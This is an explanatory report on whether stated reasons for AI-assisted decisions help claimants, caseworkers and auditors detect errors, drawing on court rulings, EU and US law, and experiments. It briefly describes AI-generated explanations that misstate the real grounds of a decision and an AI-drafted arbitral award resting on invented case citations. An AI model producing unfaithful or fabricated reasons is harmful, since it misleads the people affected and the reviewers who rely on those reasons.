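# Do AI Explanations Help Outsiders Catch Mistakes?

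## How stated reasons could reveal an AI mistake

An explanation of an AI output is any account of why the system produced it. Engineers have built explanations into their systems since the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN included a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Lawmakers and courts have since begun to ask for a narrower kind of explanation, a statement of reasons, in which a deciding body tells someone outside it the grounds for a particular decision. People often want reasons for a further purpose. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) mentions laying the groundwork for a challenge. A challenge is mostly worth making when the decision is wrong, so it matters whether someone who reads the reasons can tell.

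In an invented case, a woman earns £240 a month and claims a benefit open to anyone earning less than £1,000. An AI system reads her payslip, records her monthly income as £2,400 and recommends refusal. A caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the agency writes to tell her that her income is above the limit.

A similar arrangement is already on trial in Britain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and that staff then review those claims and make the decisions. In an answer that UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

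### Five kinds of error

The woman's refusal rests on a wrong input. The rule is right, and 2,400 is more than 1,000, so a reader who checks the reasoning step by step finds nothing to object to. But the fault could have been somewhere else.

The system might read the payslip correctly but apply a wrong rule because the programmers typed in a limit of £200. A rule can also be wrong because it uses a factor it should not use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The discrimination suit in his case centred on hiring software that counted a personality test irrelevant to the low-skill service work he wanted.

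Or suppose the limit and the figures are right, but the claimant shares a flat with her sister. The law adds up the incomes of couples. The system treats the sister as a partner and adds her wages. The facts on file are true and the rule is in the law, but the system has misapplied it, because the rule does not cover the claimant.

The fourth kind arises when the agency relies on a statistical prediction. A model might estimate from a claimant's spending patterns how likely she is to have undeclared income. Even if it is right 95 times in 100, she may be one of the other five. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model marks Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegans tend to take in less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him.

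Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, express the difference in symbols, adapted here to the benefit case. Let *x* be the claimant's real characteristics and *x̃* the characteristics on file. Let *p(x)* be the real probability that someone with her characteristics has hidden income, and *p̂* the model's estimate of it. The agency refuses the claim whenever *p̂(x̃)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. If *x̃* differs from *x*, the input is wrong. If *p̂* differs from *p*, the model is wrong, which is the statistical counterpart of a wrong rule. Even when the file and the model are both correct, the agency can refuse an honest claimant, because any probability below 1 leaves room for exceptions, and whoever set *τ* accepted some of those in advance.

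The last kind is a defect that shows only across many cases. In a real example from 2025, which involved data matching rather than AI, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit for families whom Home Office travel records showed leaving the country and not coming back. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and suspended payments as it opened them, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Among the people affected were residents of Northern Ireland who had flown out and come home through Ireland and over the land border. Each family could see that its own return journey was missing, but someone had to compare many files to see that the border was producing the gaps. Each of those files was also wrong individually, so the five kinds overlap. HMRC eventually confirmed 38% of the matches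 it investigated as ineligible. Another 59% turned out to be eligible, or dropped out because payroll records showed a job in the UK.

### Forms of explanation

A list of weighted factors ranks the inputs by how much they influenced the output, such as income (strongly against) and household size (slightly in favour). LIME, a widely used method, invents cases similar to the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the weights.

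A counterfactual explanation states which change in the facts would have changed the decision. "Had your monthly income been under £1,000, we would have paid" reveals the mistake to a claimant who knows her income is already below that. But many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and most would not help her find the mistake. Huang and Grote make this point with the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application is rejected because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. They conclude that the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

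A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer. In the benefit case, it might go through the payslip, the figure, the limit and the conclusion. It is useful because it can include the steps in between, such as "the claimant lives with her partner".

A post-hoc explanation is one that a person or program produces after the output to account for it. The term covers any format, so it includes most factor lists and counterfactuals, which an algorithm separate from the model generates. In the table below, the label refers to an account in ordinary prose, such as a language model might write for the agency once the refusal is final. This account can be wrong whether or not the decision is. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it.

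Cited evidence identifies the document, record or legal provision behind a step, such as a particular payslip, line or regulation. It comes closest to a checkable reason, which is a stated ground that the reader can test against something other than the system's own output, with less work than redoing the task.

The table shows the most that each form of explanation could reveal if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. Researchers have to test faithfulness separately.

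| Form | Wrong input | Wrong rule | Rule misapplied | Prediction fails for this person | Defect across many cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted factors | Only if the recorded value appears | Yes, for a forbidden factor | Seldom | A hint | Only if someone pools cases |
| Counterfactual | If it concerns the wrong figure | If it concerns the wrong limit or factor | Sometimes | A hint | Only if someone pools cases |
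| Reasoning trace | If it repeats the figure | If it states the rule | Yes | A hint | Only if someone pools cases |
| Post-hoc prose | If it repeats the figure | If it states the rule | Possibly | Seldom | Only if someone pools cases |
| Cited evidence | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Only if someone pools cases |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that factor weights and counterfactuals can show even a reader with sound intuitions only that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of the case. Suppose the weights imply that asking for a bigger loan raises the chance of approval. That looks absurd, and the model is probably wrong about some applicants like this one, but it may still be right about this one.

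She needs other material to overturn the decision itself, and Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds. She can show that a recorded value is wrong and that correcting it changes the result, which is enough in the £2,400 case. She can present evidence that the system never considered, just as a student whose work a detector flags for cheating could provide drafts and a version history. Or she can learn that equally good models give different results in her case. If 35 out of 100 such models would approve payment and 65 would reject it, at least 35 are wrong about what her data warrant, whichever answer is correct. A letter that lists factors contains none of this material, except perhaps the recorded value.

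### Three readers

The caseworker is the user, who receives the system's output and decides whether to follow it. The claimant is the affected person. An outside reviewer is a court, appeal body, auditor, regulator, journalist or researcher who did not make the decision. Affected people and outside reviewers are both third parties. This report is mainly about whether they can catch mistakes, although much of the evidence people quote comes from users.

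The caseworker has the file open, knows the rules and has seen what the system did with last week's claims, but has no independent knowledge of the claimant's life. If the file lists the claimant's income as £2,400 and the caseworker doesn't have the payslip, the caseworker will take that figure as correct.

The claimant knows this is wrong without needing any expertise. She is much less able to catch a mistake that lies elsewhere. She probably cannot say whether £200 is the correct limit, and she may not realise that living with her sister is relevant. Huang and Grote compare her position to that of a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them the doctor needs to hear about. They propose case workers who would help people work out what to ask.

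An auditor can find patterns and causes that no parent could learn about from a letter. The National Audit Office found the Northern Ireland pattern without looking at individual Child Benefit claims. It also traced many of the wrong suspensions to HMRC's decision to drop an upfront check of payroll records, which had removed 12% of matches during the pilot. But no auditor working from the travel data could have known that one mother was in hospital with sepsis on the day of her supposed flight, a case reported in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. Journalists can collect individual stories like hers until a pattern appears. For example, The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC told Simon Pilbrow it had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna.

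### The argument for error-finding

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) made an early and influential version of the argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Someone with the answers can compare them with what should have mattered. The argument has four premises.

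1. When an output is wrong, the stated reasons expose the fault.
2. A third party can recognise it.
3. The third party will look and will act.
4. Someone is able and obliged to correct the decision.

The argument needs all four premises to hold. If each premise holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, reasons lead to a correction in about 41% of wrong decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

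The Child Benefit letters show the chain working, though imperfectly. HMRC wrote to Jessica Paine, a university lecturer, that it had information that she had "left the UK" in March 2024. She knew at once that this was wrong, because she had never checked in for the flight. She sent in her bank statements and medical records to prove it, though "very begrudgingly", The Detail reports. HMRC was able to correct its decisions, and within two to four weeks of the problem emerging it had begun to change the process, bringing back a simplified payroll check and letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. But conditions here were about as favourable as they get, because the stated reason was a simple claim about Paine's own movements and the loss of money gave her a strong motive to object.

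How much someone contesting a decision has to recognise depends on whether she wants it reviewed or overturned. Huang and Grote distinguish the information needed for each and require only enough to trigger a review. The statement "My income is £240" easily meets that standard, but a suspicion that the model is unreliable for people like her might not.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides the chain differently, by where a challenge fails. A person may get no reason, or a reason without the evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face an appeal body with no clear standards, or win an appeal that changes nothing. The missing reason corresponds to premise 1, the missing evidence roughly to premise 2, and the other three failures to premise 4. None corresponds to premise 3, because Stewart studied cases that someone had already challenged, so people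 who read the letter and did nothing were left out.

### The rival argument

The rival argument is that the mere presence of reasons makes people more likely to accept a decision or see it as fair, whatever the quality of those reasons. This is the legitimation effect. Martens and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability", in which a convincing explanation leaves the real grounds of a decision unexamined. They also list five purposes for which organisations provide explanations, including getting people to accept and adopt the system and revealing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. The same text often has to serve both of these purposes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention both without apparent concern, writing that "explanation can be used to prevent errors and increase trust".

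The effect might work this way on the claimant who lives with her sister. The agency writes that her household income exceeds the limit for couples and cites the regulation. She wrongly concludes that the law treats sisters as a couple, and because the letter looks careful and official, she lets it go. If the agency had refused her without giving a reason, she might have phoned to ask. A letter can have this effect even if every statement in it is true. In one example from Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but it leaves out that being a man would have secured it too.

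The two arguments can both be true, even of the same letter, because the people who receive it have different errors in their files. Suppose that 100 claimants are wrongly refused and that 20 of them would object if the letter gave no reasons. When the agency adds reasons, 30 claimants can see the fault, and 24 of them object. The other 70 find the letter persuasive, and only 7 of them object, where 14 would have done so before. Objections rise from 20 to 31, even though the reasons made most claimants less likely to object. If the reasons expose the fault in only 10 cases, the same rates give 8 objections from that group and 9 from the other 90, for a total of 17, which is fewer than the 20 without reasons.

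## What the legal duty to give reasons demands and why

The agency that wrote to the claimant about her income probably had to give her a reason. Statutes and courts in many countries require public bodies, and some private ones, to give reasons for their decisions. Lawyers offer four arguments for this duty, and only one is that reasons help outsiders find errors.

The first defence of the duty to give reasons is that it disciplines decision-makers. A caseworker who has to write down why a claim fails may notice while writing that it should succeed, and correct the error before issuing the decision. The duty also makes review possible, because the claimant can see what to challenge and the tribunal can see what to test. Some lawyers argue that respect requires giving an explanation to anyone who loses money through an official decision, even if the decision is right and an appeal would be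 hopeless. Reasons may also help that person accept the result. Governments tend to count this as a benefit, although critics of AI explanations worry about the same legitimation effect.

Reasons can serve one of these purposes without serving another. If software writes the letter after the caseworker has clicked "refuse", the letter cannot have made the caseworker think harder, but it may still help the claimant spot a wrong figure.

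### Reasons in court

English law has no general duty to give reasons, so judges have had to decide when fairness requires them. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder challenged how the Home Secretary set the minimum number of years they had to serve as punishment. Judges recommended a figure, which the Home Secretary could depart from, but the prisoners were told neither the recommendation nor the reasoning. Lord Mustill pointed out that a prisoner who knows only the facts of his case and the number of years has almost no way to tell whether the decision went wrong. He thought there should be "an effective means of detecting the kind of error" that would entitle a court to intervene. The House of Lords held that the prisoners must be told the judges' recommendation, the gist of the judges' reasons, and the Home Secretary's reasons for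 any departure. This reasoning is very close to the argument for explaining AI decisions so that outsiders can find errors. The prisoners had received only a number, which is also what many scoring systems produce.

American courts judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order, so the agency cannot replace a bad reason with a better one in court. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a company's reorganisation only on terms that stopped its managers from profiting on shares they had bought while the plan was pending. The Commission's stated ground was that earlier court decisions forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider that defence because the Commission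 had not based its order on that experience.

The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result, and this time gave its experience as the reason. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. The stated reasons had revealed a bad ground but not a wrong result, so anyone who counts successful challenges as corrected mistakes will overcount. The rule in *Chenery* excludes post-hoc explanations that lawyers devise during a lawsuit, but not those that an agency writes after making its decision and before announcing it.

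In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census. Ross's memo said that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. But the parties had added more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, which showed that Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court concluded that the Voting Rights Act reason was "contrived" and sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question.

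Nobody could have found this fault by reading the memo. The memo still mattered, because it committed Ross to a specific explanation that the emails could contradict. But states, cities and advocacy groups had to sue to get the emails, and a person refused a benefit will usually have only the equivalent of the memo.

In the European Union, the duty to give reasons comes from the treaties. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes reasons in the right to good administration. Both provisions apply to the Union's own institutions, while national agencies mostly follow national rules. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice explained that the reasoning must be clear enough for the people concerned to know why the institution acted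 and for the court to review it. Whether the reasons are correct is a separate question, so an institution can satisfy the duty with reasons that are clear but wrong. This makes sense for finding errors, because wrong reasons are easiest to challenge when they are stated clearly.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Unlike the cases above, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) involved a machine. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out in detail what someone can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused to give or extend a contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK, which would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy.

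CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, citing trade secrecy, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and the court held that this did not let her understand where the score came from. The company disclosed nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city replied that the company had already done enough, so she took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

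That court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company appeared to have explained something other than the assessment that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the company's account was true. The court asked the CJEU whether the law entitled her to all of this, and observed that otherwise a company could supply incorrect information.

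Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person subject to automated decision-making to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU held that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Merely handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. An explanation is still required when the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the mismatch was real, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain it.

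The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. However, the Court did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores, or any other way to test whether the company's new account was true. She has a separate right to see the data held on her and check that it is correct, which would be enough in a case like the £2,400 one. But if the fault were in the formula, she would largely have to trust the company's account.

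A company that claims trade secrecy, or that says disclosure would reveal other people's data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. It did not take up the Vienna court's suggestion that whoever receives the secret material should also check the company's account against it. A careful judge might do so anyway, but the judgment only requires the authority or court to balance the interests.

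The problem in CK's case was also unusually easy to spot, because a very good score is inconsistent with a refusal for poor credit. A false account consistent with the refusal would have raised no suspicion. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the national court must decide the case. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert credit-scoring firms to the right of access.

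### The duties in force in December 2026

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover fewer cases than people often suppose. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. If a caseworker reads the system's recommendation and makes a real decision, Article 22 does not apply. The CJEU narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A scoring company such as Dun & Bradstreet can therefore owe an explanation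 when a phone operator turns down a customer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 and to let organisations reject access requests that they can show are abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection. The second change might affect someone who wants her data to contest a refusal. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the wording that the CJEU applied remains in force. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already permits most solely automated decisions, provided that people are told about them and can contest them.

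Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used for public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a caseworker signed it.

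An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its own starting date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk appear to be among those postponed. A claimant who relied on it today could expect the agency to reply that the right is in force but does not yet apply to any system. It is safer to assume that the right will become usable in December 2027.

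American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored", a phrase close to the CJEU's. If a lender's model marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see how that relates to her creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

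A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes these notices more useful. If the refusal rests on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. This provides much of what Huang and Grote wanted for Aisha, the mortgage applicant, but only for credit reports and not for other data a lender might feed into a model.

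The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. That November it proposed to remove liability for "disparate impact", meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Neither step repealed the duty to send reasons, but the proposal would remove one way of pursuing defects that show only across many cases. When online platforms remove users' posts, the EU's Digital Services Act says they must give them a comparable statement of reasons.

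### Does writing reasons make people decide better?

Of the four purposes, discipline would require the least, because it needs neither an alert claimant nor an appeal. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested it on serving judges in China. An earlier version in Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details.

The 145 judges read about a woman who had been robbed by three men. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and what the sentence should be. Some also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. The bribe was irrelevant to whether she had acted in self-defence.

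Judges who decided straight away gave the corrupt official 2.04 years on average and the other woman 0.74. Among judges who had to write their reasons first, the averages were 0.96 and 0.62, so the gap fell from 1.3 years to about a third of a year. Judges who wrote first still took account of things that should count. In a separate theft case, a previous conviction added roughly a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first.

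The groups were small, with about 25 judges in each of the two that decided straight away, and the narrowing of the gap was only marginally significant. Writing may not be what narrowed the gap. A third set of judges wrote nothing but had to wait one minute before deciding, and they gave sentences of 0.98 and 0.65 years, almost the same as the writers'.

Another experiment in Liu's dissertation is more informative about letters written after the decision, because both groups of judges wrote reasons and only the order differed. In the case they judged, a poor man had injured a stranger while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, and the law required him to pay full compensation. Of the judges who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 out of 37 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 out of 44 of those who decided first. If writing reasons disciplines judges, it seems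 to matter a great deal that they write them before deciding.

Officials who know they will have to give reasons might still decide differently, even if they write the reasons after deciding. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) looked for this effect outside the laboratory. American procurement officials had to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only above a certain value. The requirement led them to put more contracts out to competition. They presumably found justifying an exception a nuisance, and they could avoid it by holding a competition, as the law preferred. A benefits agency that has to explain refusals but not approvals might approve more claims for the same reason, including some that it should refuse.

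The effect is not universal. *Does reason giving affect political attitudes?* reports a survey experiment in which some people gave reasons before stating their opinions on six British political issues. Their views were barely more consistent or stable, and hardly less polarised, than those of people who had not done so.

Written reasons can also fail to remove or reveal a bias. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 339 legal practitioners to apply ambiguous rules, such as whether leaving out containers of drinking water counts as littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Sympathy affected the decisions in two of the four scenarios, even when the practitioners' written reasons never mentioned the fact that made the difference. Katz also recounts an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges' rulings depended heavily on who the defendant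 was, but their written reasons cited only law and policy, so a reviewer reading them would have found nothing wrong.

"Better" is hard to define where law and fairness conflict. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on cases where following the formal rule would produce an unjust result. The experiments varied whether people had to give reasons, to see whether this made them less willing to depart from the rule. They also tested whether ruling on a hard case affects a later ruling on an easy one, or the reverse, and how giving reasons changes that effect. If giving reasons does make people stick to the rule, anyone who thinks rules should prevail will consider that an improvement, but it will hurt a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

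*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), by the same two researchers, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals on such cases, over about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons affected the humans' decisions but had little effect on the models'. Newer models have since replaced these three, and many write out long reasoning before they answer, so the result may not carry over. Still, it suggests that an agency cannot assume a model will decide more carefully because it has to give reasons.

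### When a model drafts the reasons

Suppose the caseworker refuses the claim and a language model then writes the letter. In the published version of the Chinese experiments, Liu found that delegating the writing of reasons to another person, as some judges do with law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. Judges who expect a clerk to find the arguments perhaps feel less need to look for them. The experiment did not test delegation to software, but there is no obvious reason why a model would make a judge more careful than a clerk does. The discipline argument therefore largely fails for a letter drafted this way.

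Scholars disagree about how much that matters. Some specialists in European administrative law think the standards developed for human officials are also sufficient for machines. When a caseworker refuses support to the parent of a sick child because the illness is not "serious" under the statute, nobody asks what happened in the caseworker's brain. The parent needs to know the rule, the facts that counted and how the rule applies to them. A court can test all of that regardless of who drafted the letter, and the agency remains responsible for sending it. On this view, the parent could read a perfectly accurate description of the model's internal workings and still learn nothing about whether the refusal was lawful.

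One proposed safeguard would allow machine-assisted decisions only where people cannot easily tell them from human ones. This test seems weak because language models are best at fluent imitation, and a letter can sound exactly like a caseworker wrote it while stating the wrong income.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, takes the opposite view, that in many cases a human being has to do the reasoning. He allows exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters such as a fishing licence. He relies mainly on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development near land that First Nations women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, and he had relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider them himself. Pasquale thinks relying on a model's draft is open to the same objection. His more basic objection is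 that a legal opinion is supposed to reflect real engagement with the person's case, which a model only simulates. He concedes that it can be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official thought about a case or merely signed.

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award because its reasoning depended on invented cases. The arbitrator had ruled against an association of care providers, whose lawyers then looked up the authorities he cited. Three of the citations led to completely different judgments, and those three were the only authorities supporting his own reasoning (Gluckstein, *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*). The court found that he had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons (Ziegler and Cyr, *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, 2026). This was the first publicly reported annulment of its kind, according to Mayer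 Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court did not prohibit AI drafting. According to BLG (2026), a Canadian law firm, neither using AI to draft nor citing a false reference would automatically undo an award. The court annulled this one because the invented cases were central to the reasoning and the decision-maker has to be the author of the reasons.

The court's principle about authorship supports Pasquale, but the way the fault came to light supports the other side. The lawyers caught it by looking up the award's citations, and they could have caught a human forger the same way, without knowing who or what had written the award. For a third party looking for errors, being able to check a stated reason matters more than knowing whether anyone thought it. If the model had cited real cases but misjudged the evidence, the lawyers would have had much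 less to go on.

Who wrote the reasons still matters somewhat for finding errors. Reasons used to take time to write, so a detailed letter was modest evidence that someone had read the file. Zamir (2024), in *With no reason*, proposes letting the parties to civil disputes agree to a ruling without reasons, partly to relieve the courts. When a model can write reasons with almost no effort, a long and careful letter is little evidence of how much attention the case received. The American Arbitration Association has launched a service that its chief technology officer describes, in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, as intended "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output.

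Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals could keep errors from being corrected. Under the plan, which Pasquale describes, a Google model would draft rulings from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would check and sign each one. The time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. A claimant who loses can go to court, but the court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts usually defer on questions of fact because the official heard and weighed the evidence. If the referee has only skimmed a draft, the claimant may see exactly which fact the ruling got wrong and still be unable to get a court to reconsider it.

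## How to measure whether an explanation helps people catch errors

Suppose an agency starts giving reasons in its refusal letters and wants to know whether claimants now catch more of its mistakes. Asking claimants how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with the explanation would not show how many wrong decisions they can spot, although it would be the easiest thing to do.

### Trust, satisfaction and accuracy

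Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system that got steadily worse. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, then for 50%, and in the last block for none. The average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and 12.5% of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed a decline. Yet participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations in the last block. This share equals their accuracy in that block, because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers.

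Satisfaction can mislead in a different way, because people may like an explanation for saving them the work of checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users found an AI system for reviewing scientific literature easy to use, and after a short session 35% of them reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Questions written for affected people can also mislead. A questionnaire in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) asks whether the information lets people find and correct misunderstandings of their situation. The claimant who lives with her sister might well say yes, because the letter has convinced her that only she misunderstood.

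Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be high even when people miss most errors. It counts accepting a right output the same as rejecting a wrong one, and there are usually many more right outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reader who accepts everything scores 98% without catching any errors.

### Four measures

Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. She rejects 12 of the wrong ones and accepts 72 of the 80 right ones.

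The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reader rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. This rate is not enough on its own, because a reader who rejects everything scores 100%. Something close to this happened in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where five language models, rather than people, reviewed restaurant recommendations. The models rejected nearly all the wrong recommendations, with or without an account of the checks supposedly behind them. But as that account grew more detailed, the share of right recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

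The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs, right and wrong, that a reader accepts. Of 100 recommendations, the caseworker accepts 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so her rate is 80%. This rate doesn't show good judgement, even though it matches the share of recommendations that are right, because someone who accepted 80 at random would have the same rate and would catch only about 4 of the 20 errors.

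Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reader tells right outputs from wrong ones, apart from any general leaning to accept or reject. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. The formula is

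d′ = z(acceptance of right outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The caseworker accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which gives 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. A reader who accepts both at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however high that rate is.

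Response bias is a person's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting the AI's outputs. It is usually measured as c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right outputs) + z(acceptance of wrong outputs)]. For the caseworker, c is about −0.5, and the negative sign means she leans towards accepting. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance helps people do better when the AI is more accurate than they are, but makes them do worse when the AI is less accurate.

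Two readers can have the same sensitivity and very different results. This example adapts one about recognising faces from Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). One reader accepts 84% of right outputs and 16% of wrong ones, and another accepts 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the first has no response bias and the second has a bias toward accepting, with a c of about −1. If half the outputs are wrong, the first reader is 84% accurate and catches 84% of the errors, while the second is 74% accurate and catches 50%.

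These formulas can fail in small tests. If a reader rejects all five wrong outputs, her acceptance rate for wrong outputs is 0% and z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6, or about 8%.

Some researchers instead have people answer before they see the AI's advice and then count who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as changing a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Counting switches shows the effect of the advice more directly, but it leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI from the start, whom a good explanation might have helped.

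### How similar accuracy can hide missed errors

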